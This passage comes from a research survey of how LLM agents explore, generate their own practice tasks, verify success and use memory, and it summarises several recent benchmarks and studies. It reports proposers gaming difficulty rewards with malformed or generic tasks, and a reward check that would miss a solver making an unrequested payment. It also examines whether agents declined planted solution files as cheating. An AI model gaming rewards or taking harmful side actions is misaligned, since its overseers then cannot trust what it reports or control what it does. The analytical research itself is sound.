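| No training | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Invented without exploring | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Derived from exploration | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Derived, with subtasks and partial credit | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Written by people | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Derived with subtasks, then written by people | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Invented tasks hardly helped, and on ScienceWorld the model ended up slightly worse than with no training. Exploring first made a large difference, though some of it may come from better checking. The invented tasks had no saved end state, so the system treated the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. Tasks written by people were still the best single source. Practising on derived tasks first and human ones afterwards worked even better, but it included 200 extra training steps, which may explain some of the gain.

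Human tasks have the advantage that somebody wants the result. Mai and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues describe the same problem with every other source. Training maximises the expected reward on tasks drawn from a generated distribution, p_train, but users care about the expected reward on their own tasks, p_target, which the system doesn't know. Better scores on p_train are useful only as far as the two distributions overlap. An agent could become very good at sorting a kitchen's spoons by length, a feasible, new and suitably difficult task, without becoming more useful to anyone.

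Some measurements show such drift. When CuES used its pool of concepts on WebShop, the share of generated tasks that passed the check rose from 17% to 21%, and the tasks repeated one another less. But their distance from the benchmark's own tasks, measured on numerical representations of the text, nearly tripled. Mai and colleagues consider this deliberate broadening, which is reasonable if the benchmark's tasks are narrow, but a developer who knows only p_train cannot tell useful breadth from drift.

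A trained proposer can drift further, because it learns whatever earns reward. According to *J-Zero* (2026), rewarding difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicate or malformed tasks. Without quality checks, SCOPE's proposer switched from writing tasks about the document it was given to writing generic, unrelated ones. For search agents, *SearchMaster* (2026) describes questions that only appear to need several searches. One response is to leave the proposer untrained. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) samples tasks from a fixed generator and gives more weight to those that are hard for the current solver. This removes the proposer's incentive to game the reward, though a task that is hard because it makes no sense would still get more weight.

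Other systems tie practice tasks to real use. AgentEvolver does this directly by mixing benchmark tasks with generated ones. Some methods covered in the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) turn an agent's failed attempts into new tasks, which works well if the failures come from user requests but badly if they come from earlier generated tasks.

People still set the outer goal in all of these systems. They told Voyager to seek variety, wrote the profiles and preferences for AgentEvolver, and chose the reward formulas for Explorer-Zero and SPADE. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which train a proposer and a solver together but keep a fixed way of validating answers. An agent that chooses its own tasks under a fixed reward therefore does not fully meet the requirement that a curious agent choose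 what to investigate. For most practical purposes this is an advantage, because developers can use the reward to specify what the agent should practise for.

### Checking success without an answer key

A new task doesn't come with a test of success. In some fields, success can be checked by running the result. Absolute Zero can do this by executing code, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model alternates between inserting bugs into software and fixing them. Most tasks on websites or in apps can't be checked this way.

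The simplest substitute is to ask a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded, but this can fail. Voyager's checker sometimes didn't recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. In AgentEvolver, training with a simple judge barely improved the agent, even though the tasks were good. Scoring rules, such as giving zero for irrelevant or repeated steps, helped, and reference solutions brought the results close to those from human-curated data.

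The reference solution is available because the explorer acted before anyone wrote the task. This solution can be well beyond what the learner could do alone, and the judge only has to compare two records instead of working out the answer. But the task description can still be wrong. If the explorer moved a mug and the model wrote "move the cup", a solver that moves a cup follows the instruction but fails the check. Explorer-Zero's filter requires every object named in a task to appear in the proposer's record, which would catch a cup that the proposer never saw, but not one that it saw and did not move.

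Comparing saved states avoids the need for a judge but requires deciding which differences matter. In ALFWorld, for example, Explorer-Zero accepts any apple in place of the one the proposer used. For open-ended tasks, which have no single correct end state, J-Zero trains a judge together with the other two models, but all three may then drift together. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) develops tasks and their checks together, using attempts by several different agents so that errors peculiar to one model don't shape the benchmark.

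### Practising where mistakes count

A proposer that targets a 50% success rate looks for tasks that the agent will fail half the time. A failed attempt uses only computing time in a copy of the environment, but on a live system it may also cause problems for other people.

Explorer ran on real websites. Its 94,000 accepted attempts contain about 725,000 actions, such as clicks, scrolls and typed text, and the 81,000 rejected attempts added more. Pahuja and colleagues spread the load across sites, excluded violent and explicit ones, and monitored a sample of the attempts. They also told the agents to stop at a login page, a request for payment or a CAPTCHA, a test designed to block bots. The verifier still accepted attempts that lacked only the final login and payment.

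These are sensible limits, but the rule about stopping was an instruction in a prompt, so it worked only if the model recognised the situation and followed the rule. If one attempt in 10,000 had gone through with an order, the project would have made 17 or 18 purchases. Some actions before payment can also affect other people. One generated task was to start reserving a rental truck, which on some sites might hold a vehicle that a customer wants. The limits also restrict what an agent can learn, because the data contain little from behind a login and nothing about what happens after a purchase.

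Resettable copies avoid these problems. Training with GRPO also needs them, because all eight attempts in a group should start from the same state. If the task is to buy the last ticket to a concert on a live site, the first success makes the task impossible for the other seven. Zhai and colleagues run every copy of an environment as a separate process, so parallel attempts can't interfere with one another.

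When an agent practises in a copy of an environment, only the reward can teach it to avoid harmful mistakes, and Explorer-Zero's reward can miss them. Its check for AppWorld compares only the apps that the task mentions and that the proposer changed. If a task did not mention payments, a solver that completed a to-do list but also sent money to a stranger through a payment app would get full reward, so training would not discourage the payment. A developer could instead compare every app and reject any other change, but this would also punish harmless side effects, such as marking a message as read.

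Liu and colleagues acknowledge in *Explorer-Zero* that their checks measure whether the agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. For use outside benchmarks, they recommend access controls, limits on what an agent may do, and human oversight of consequential operations. These safeguards would also have to cover the proposer, since it carries out every task before the solver sees it.

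## Remembering discoveries and acting on them

An agent that keeps no record of what it has found will explore the same places again. A memory can prevent this and direct the search. With a list of opened drawers, the agent can tell which ones are left, and with a saved position, it can start from there. Luo and colleagues count this reuse of past trajectories among the drivers of exploration. It helps only if the record is right and the agent acts on it, but records are often wrong and agents often fail to use them.

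### Returning to a promising state

Go-Explore, an algorithm for hard video games and robot control, keeps an archive of the states it has reached. In each round, it picks a promising state, returns to it, explores from there and adds interesting new states to the archive. Returning first matters because an agent that explores on the way often fails to arrive. If a room is ten moves away and the agent makes a random detour on one move in ten, it reaches the room without a detour only 35% of the time. The archive also prevents the agent from forgetting how to reach a place it once found.

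In the original algorithm, programmers had to decide what counted as interesting. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they had the program save a state if the player had reached a new location or held more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) left these decisions to GPT-4, so nobody has to specify beforehand what a discovery will look like. The harness numbers the archived states and prompts the model to choose the most promising one. The model then takes a few actions from that state, given a list of the actions it has already tried there. The harness then prompts it to judge whether each new state is relevant to the task or could lead somewhere useful.

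One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, computing 10 − 4 leaves 6, 9 and 13. There are at most 1,152 sequences of operations, so a program that tries them all always succeeds eventually. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 hard problems within 150 operations, on average 70.8% faster than such a program. Agents using ReAct and Reflexion stopped improving and fell behind the program. In a text game that requires long routes, only Intelligent Go-Explore found the solutions.

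These comparisons count actions but not calls to GPT-4, so they favour the method where actions are limited and model calls are plentiful. The harness also relies on a simulator that can restore any saved state. Lu and colleagues suggest that without one, the model could return to a state by repeating the actions from a past trajectory. That would work in a kitchen that stays the same, but not in a shop whose stock has changed.

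### Training on the agent's own tips

An archive helps an agent only while the agent can access it. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMPO², a method that uses memory to change what a model tries during training and then trains the benefit into the model's weights.

Their example is a ScienceWorld task in which the agent must focus on a red light bulb and then build a circuit to turn it on. The agent starts in a hallway with no bulb. After ordinary GRPO training, it follows the instruction literally, tries to focus on the missing bulb and fails. The next attempt fails the same way, because only a score carries over from a failed attempt.

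With EMPO², the model ends each attempt by writing one sentence about what it did, what it learned and how far it was from finishing. The harness stores this tip with the attempt's score. In about a quarter of the training rounds, the harness searches at each step for tips from similar situations and adds up to ten of them to the prompt, starting with those from the highest-scoring attempts. In one case, after reading a tip that the bulb wasn't in the hallway, the agent went to the workshop.

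GRPO multiplies each action's advantage by a ratio ρ, which is the probability that the updated model gives the action divided by the probability that the previous model gave it. For rounds played with tips, the training program picks one of two versions of ρ at random:

- On-policy (one round in three): ρ = π_new(a | s, u, tips) / π_old(a | s, u, tips)
- Off-policy (two rounds in three): ρ = π_new(a | s, u) / π_old(a | s, u)

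Here a is the action, s the current state and u the task. The on-policy update keeps the prompt the agent used during play, including the tips, so the model learns to use them. The off-policy update leaves the tips out, so the model learns to take the same successful actions without them.

This partly overcomes the limit that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does some of the time. Suppose that without a tip the model leaves the hallway for the workshop on 2% of attempts. Only 15% of groups of eight attempts would include this move. If a tip raises the rate to 60%, nearly every group includes it, and the off-policy update can make the move more likely without the tip. But tokens with very low probabilities made training collapse, so the program ignores any token whose probability without tips is below a threshold. These updates therefore still do not reinforce actions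 that the model would almost never take without a tip.

EMPO² also rewards the agent for reaching a state unlike those in its memory. The reward is 1/n, where n is the number of similar past states. As Dupty and colleagues had suggested, EMPO² compares states by their numerical representations instead of their exact wording. On a paint-mixing task, training without this reward levelled off at a lower score, while halving or doubling the reward mainly affected how fast and how smoothly the agent learned.

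Liu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five variants of each ScienceWorld task and tested it on 20 others, with no memory during the test. On a scale from −100 to 100, the untrained model averaged −61.3. Giving it reflections on earlier attempts, with its weights still fixed, raised the average to 17.1. Training with GRPO raised it to 33.2, and training with EMPO² raised it to 75.9. On the light-bulb task, GRPO scored 15.1 and EMPO² scored 94.3. The prompts included records of two similar solved tasks, so the agents didn't have to discover everything themselves.

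On WebShop, EMPO² succeeded on 76.9% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for GiGPO and 66.1% for GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Such a small lead is plausible if tips help most when an agent keeps failing because something it needs is somewhere else.

The trained model also became better at using new tips. Liu, Kim and colleagues transferred models to ScienceWorld tasks outside their training and let tips accumulate while the weights stayed fixed. Across three such transfers, the EMPO² model's scores rose by an average of 136% within ten rounds. Models trained with GRPO improved in some cases and failed to adapt in others. The researchers call these results preliminary.

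### How errors stay in memory

Some of the tips in EMPO² were misleading. After looking for green paint in a greenhouse, the model generated a tip that the task couldn't be completed with its current knowledge, although it could have mixed yellow and blue paint in the art studio. Showing the highest-scoring tips first limits the harm, because a tip like this usually comes from an attempt that scored badly.

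Memories that store general rules are more prone to such errors. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a false rule can return after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent notes after one failed command that knives can't be cleaned. In later games it leaves every knife dirty and fails. Deleting the note doesn't change the records of those games, and none of them shows a clean knife, so a model that draws lessons from them may write the same rule again. They found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this, but these don't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

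Rules that wrongly forbid an action are probably the hardest false rules to remove. An agent that follows a bad recommendation sees it fail, but an agent that avoids a forbidden action never sees it succeed, like the bandit player who abandons the best button after one unlucky press.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores only trajectories and outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads similar trajectories directly or has the model write guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. The guidance can extract action patterns from successes, outline a plan or warn against past mistakes. The harness chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar tasks, plus a bonus for options it has rarely used.

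The table shows success rates in percent on new tasks after ten rounds of experience, averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

| What the agent keeps | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Rules and summaries | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

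All three models did better when they kept trajectories than when they kept rules, and better still when they wrote temporary guidance from the trajectories. Stored rules can even be worse than no memory. With ExpeL, an earlier method that extracts insights from many attempts, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 7.2% of ALFWorld games, compared with 29.3% without memory. LaMer's agents did better with reflections than with raw records, but unlike these three models, they had been rewarded in training for writing reflections that led to success.

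A correct entry can also go out of date, as when an assistant remembers that a user cycles to work and the user later mentions a broken leg. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, in which the agent must infer that an old memory no longer holds. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that wrong values in an agent's memory of a conversation raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the false record. The increase was 68 points when the memory held no other evidence and 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer.

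Deleting every doubtful entry isn't safe. According to *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), dropping a current fact that a question depends on does substantially more damage than keeping an outdated one. If an agent can act, checking a doubtful entry by opening the drawer again is better than either keeping or deleting it.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover rules, remember them and use them. It has 20 text games whose rules a model couldn't know from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, plays an episode, receives a score and plays again. Its weights stay fixed, so it carries over only what its harness has kept from earlier episodes. The five hardest games last ten episodes and the others last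 five. Each agent plays every game three times from scratch.

Li, Qiu and colleagues measure improvement with a learning slope. They express each score as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible, and fit the line

y = β₀ + β₁t

where y is the average score in episode t. The slope is β₁, so a slope of 5 means that the agent gains about five points per episode. The table gives averages over all the games, with the hardest counting triple. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that let a model run commands and use files.

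| Player | Best score in a run | Average score | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, complete past episodes in the prompt | 60.9 | 48.2 | 2.87 |
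| Claude Opus 5, nothing kept between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.08 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

The researchers conclude that top-performing people beat the best agents, but the comparison favours people. The first row gives the best score among 21 to 30 college students separately for each game, whereas an agent's best score is an average over three runs. The average student did worse than every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

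In games that repeat exactly, top students varied their actions more from one episode to the next than Claude Opus 5 agents did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between consecutive action sequences was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents, which used various memory methods. When their score had just fallen, students went on to beat their own previous record in 33% of cases, and agents did so in 22%. The student figure is weak evidence because it rests on only 39 cases and the researchers had chosen these students for their high scores. In some games, however, students explored less than the agents. In one that required probing an unknown machine, the two top-scoring students had almost stopped testing by the fourth episode, while a Claude Opus 5 agent wrote programs to work out the machine's rules and scored 100.

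Results on how to store experience are mixed. With Kimi K3, putting complete past episodes in the prompt worked better than any method that distils them into lessons or workflows. With Claude Opus 5, two of the distilling methods reached higher best scores than complete episodes did. Both models did better still in OpenCode, where the model decides when to consult earlier feedback, but GPT-5 Mini did worse there than with any of the memory methods.

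In GemForge, a game where players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems, a false rule can stop an agent from exploring. One agent combined jade with opal and got slag. Its memory method then wrote a prompt telling it never to combine second- or third-tier gems, including pairs it had never tried. Its scores over five episodes were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. Another agent, with no such method, concluded from a failure that it should never combine third-tier gems, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest linking each stored rule to the episodes behind it, so that an agent can see how little evidence supports the rule.

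### Changing the details but not the rules

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. To measure the effect of these changes, the researchers also had agents play the same version of these games ten times in a row. The table compares the learning slopes, all measured in OpenCode.

| Model | Same details every time | Details change |
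|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the details stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when they changed. A player can improve in a fixed game by remembering which actions worked, but in a changing one it has to know why they worked. In a game about serving dishes to a king, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing the first dish on the menu even though the menu changed. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested saltiness. In the game about promotion, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch.

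A harness can compensate for some of this weakness. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slope of 2.71 with changing details and 2.51 without.

An agent can also know a rule and still not use it well. In a game about an inn with taboos, a Claude Opus 5 agent correctly listed which guests could not have which rooms. It then gave each guest the first safe room and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

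### What agents know about their surroundings

Task scores reveal little about where such failures begin, because an agent can fail a task despite knowing the relevant facts, or succeed without knowing them. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests knowledge separately, using a method called Task2Quiz. It generates 30 text worlds with rooms, doors, containers and keys. The agent first carries out tasks that a program selects so that completing them all would involve visiting every reachable room and handling every object. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and which things are open or locked. If the agent never had a chance to see the answer, the correct reply is "non-answerable".

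The table shows the results in percent for agents that kept their full history in the prompt.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Locations | Open or locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but scored highest on the quiz, probably in part because agents that have seen less get more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable". The score therefore doesn't measure how much an agent discovered.

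Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that too little exploration limits agents' knowledge more than poor recall does. They argue this because agents did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent could learn only by trying to open it. But an agent that hadn't tried the box could have answered correctly by saying that it didn't know. A wrong answer means that the agent forgot what it had seen or claimed to know something it didn't. The questions about directions and connections support the conclusion better, because agents had often not visited the rooms they needed to see. The conclusion is plausible, particularly given how little of their environments Ye's agents found, but the quiz scores don't establish it.

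The quiz also tested three memory systems that condense or reorganise an agent's history. In all nine comparisons, agents using these systems completed fewer tasks than agents that kept the full history, and they scored higher on the quiz in only two. As with Anti-Persistence, condensing the history seems to lose details that agents need later.

### Solutions in plain sight

Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions to test whether agents use what they find. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real code), each solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a command returned the solution and was described as doing so. The table shows how often the solution appeared on the agent's screen and how often the agent opened or ran it.

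| Benchmark | Solution appeared | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

AppWorld agents saw the solution at a high rate, but this is weak evidence of exploration because they were instructed in their prompt to list the available commands first. The solution command was one of the eleven listed.

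When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, came across the solution on Terminal-Bench, it used that solution in 18% of cases at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any reasoning effort. Changing the temperature made no noticeable difference, as in the bandit experiments on reading evidence.

Prompting the agent to explore had a moderate effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 23% of all Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29%, and telling it to examine every file it found raised it to 37%. The last prompt also raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Even with that prompt, the agent left the solution file unopened in more than half of the runs in which it saw the file.

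Agents used the planted solution less often when they had a file-editing tool as well as a command line. In one harness, the share of SWE-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, while success on the original tasks rose from 5.8% to 50.8%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing without exploring first. The tool is clearly worth having for a developer, so how often an agent uses a planted solution is a poor measure of its overall quality.

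Narrow training also reduced follow-up. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks (the specialist) and another on a broader mix of command-line tasks (the generalist), then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The specialist succeeded more often on a single attempt, 44.2% against 34.5%. Over ten attempts, however, it used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the generalist, and it solved slightly fewer tasks at least once. The training data may contribute to this, because the researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task. In a command-line task, that tends to be the attempt in which the agent looked only at what it needed.

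Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning to teach agents to follow up on surprises, such as training on episodes in which files disappeared and came back, but none worked.

### Did the agents refuse to cheat?

A model might also notice a file called "solution" and leave it alone because using it seems dishonest. This would be good behaviour, but it would look the same in the counts.

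To test a related explanation, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting of a solution they didn't use, and sort the runs into five categories. No run showed suspicion that the solution was a trap, and at most 4.9% showed an explicit preference for solving the task independently. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the runs contained no mention of the solution.

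The classification had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. Some of these cases could have been counted as a preference for independent work. Others could be among the runs in which the agent mentioned the solution and moved on, which made up 45% of gpt-oss-120b's unused solutions on Terminal-Bench. A model may also avoid a solution without writing down why. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". In context, this meant without asking the user for help, but an agent could have read it more broadly.

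Other results suggest that refusal isn't the main cause. Renaming the file to README.md hardly changed how often agents used it (37.5% against 37.1%), though use should have risen if the original name had put them off. When the researchers interrupted an agent as it found the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't mention the solution, though an agent could have taken it as permission. Explicitly telling agents to run the file raised use to 95%, but this shows only that agents will use a solution when authorised to.

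Refusal is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the ignored solutions, especially on SWE-Bench, but the paper doesn't rule it out on Terminal-Bench. A better test would be to plant something equally useful that nobody could mistake for an answer key, such as a note about an unusual setting on the machine.

Agents also ignore information they are clearly allowed to use. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents acted on the correct, latest value of a fact in only 30 of the 55 episodes in which their memory had supplied it. That is close to the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions on Terminal-Bench.

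### Finding and using

Task2Quiz and the planted solutions measure different steps, which is why they seem to disagree about whether agents fail to find information or fail to use it. Engländer and colleagues placed each solution where routine commands would reveal it, so finding it took almost no exploration, and they measured whether the agent followed it up. Task2Quiz tests agents with direct questions about facts they learn only by entering a room or trying a lid, so it doesn't measure whether they would use those facts without being asked. Both results fit an agent that looks for what its current plan requires and pays little attention to anything else.

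Whether an agent would gain more from better exploration or from better use of its discoveries depends on how hard the information is to find. Suppose an agent finds a quarter of the useful facts in its environment and uses half of those. It uses one useful fact in eight, and doubling either rate would double the number it uses. If it already finds 80% of them, as on Terminal-Bench, perfect exploration could raise the number of facts it uses by only 25%, while perfect use could double it. Rewards for coverage would therefore do little for an agent that already finds most of the useful facts.

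A harness can help a model use what it discovers by detecting surprises. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built such a system for agents that operate smartphone apps. The model predicts a description of each new screen before it appears, then describes what it actually sees. The system measures how much the word probabilities for the two descriptions differ and adds up the differences for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the system searches documentation, source code and records of past attempts, and condenses what it finds into a card about the app for later prompts.

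On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the cards raised success by six percentage points on average. Some of that gain would come from the documentation no matter what triggered the search. An app with constantly changing advertisements could also set off the trigger, though the only harm would be an unnecessary search. The system responds to surprise by looking up what other people have written, so it can't help with an environment that nobody has documented. In that case, the agent would have to respond to surprise by running an experiment.
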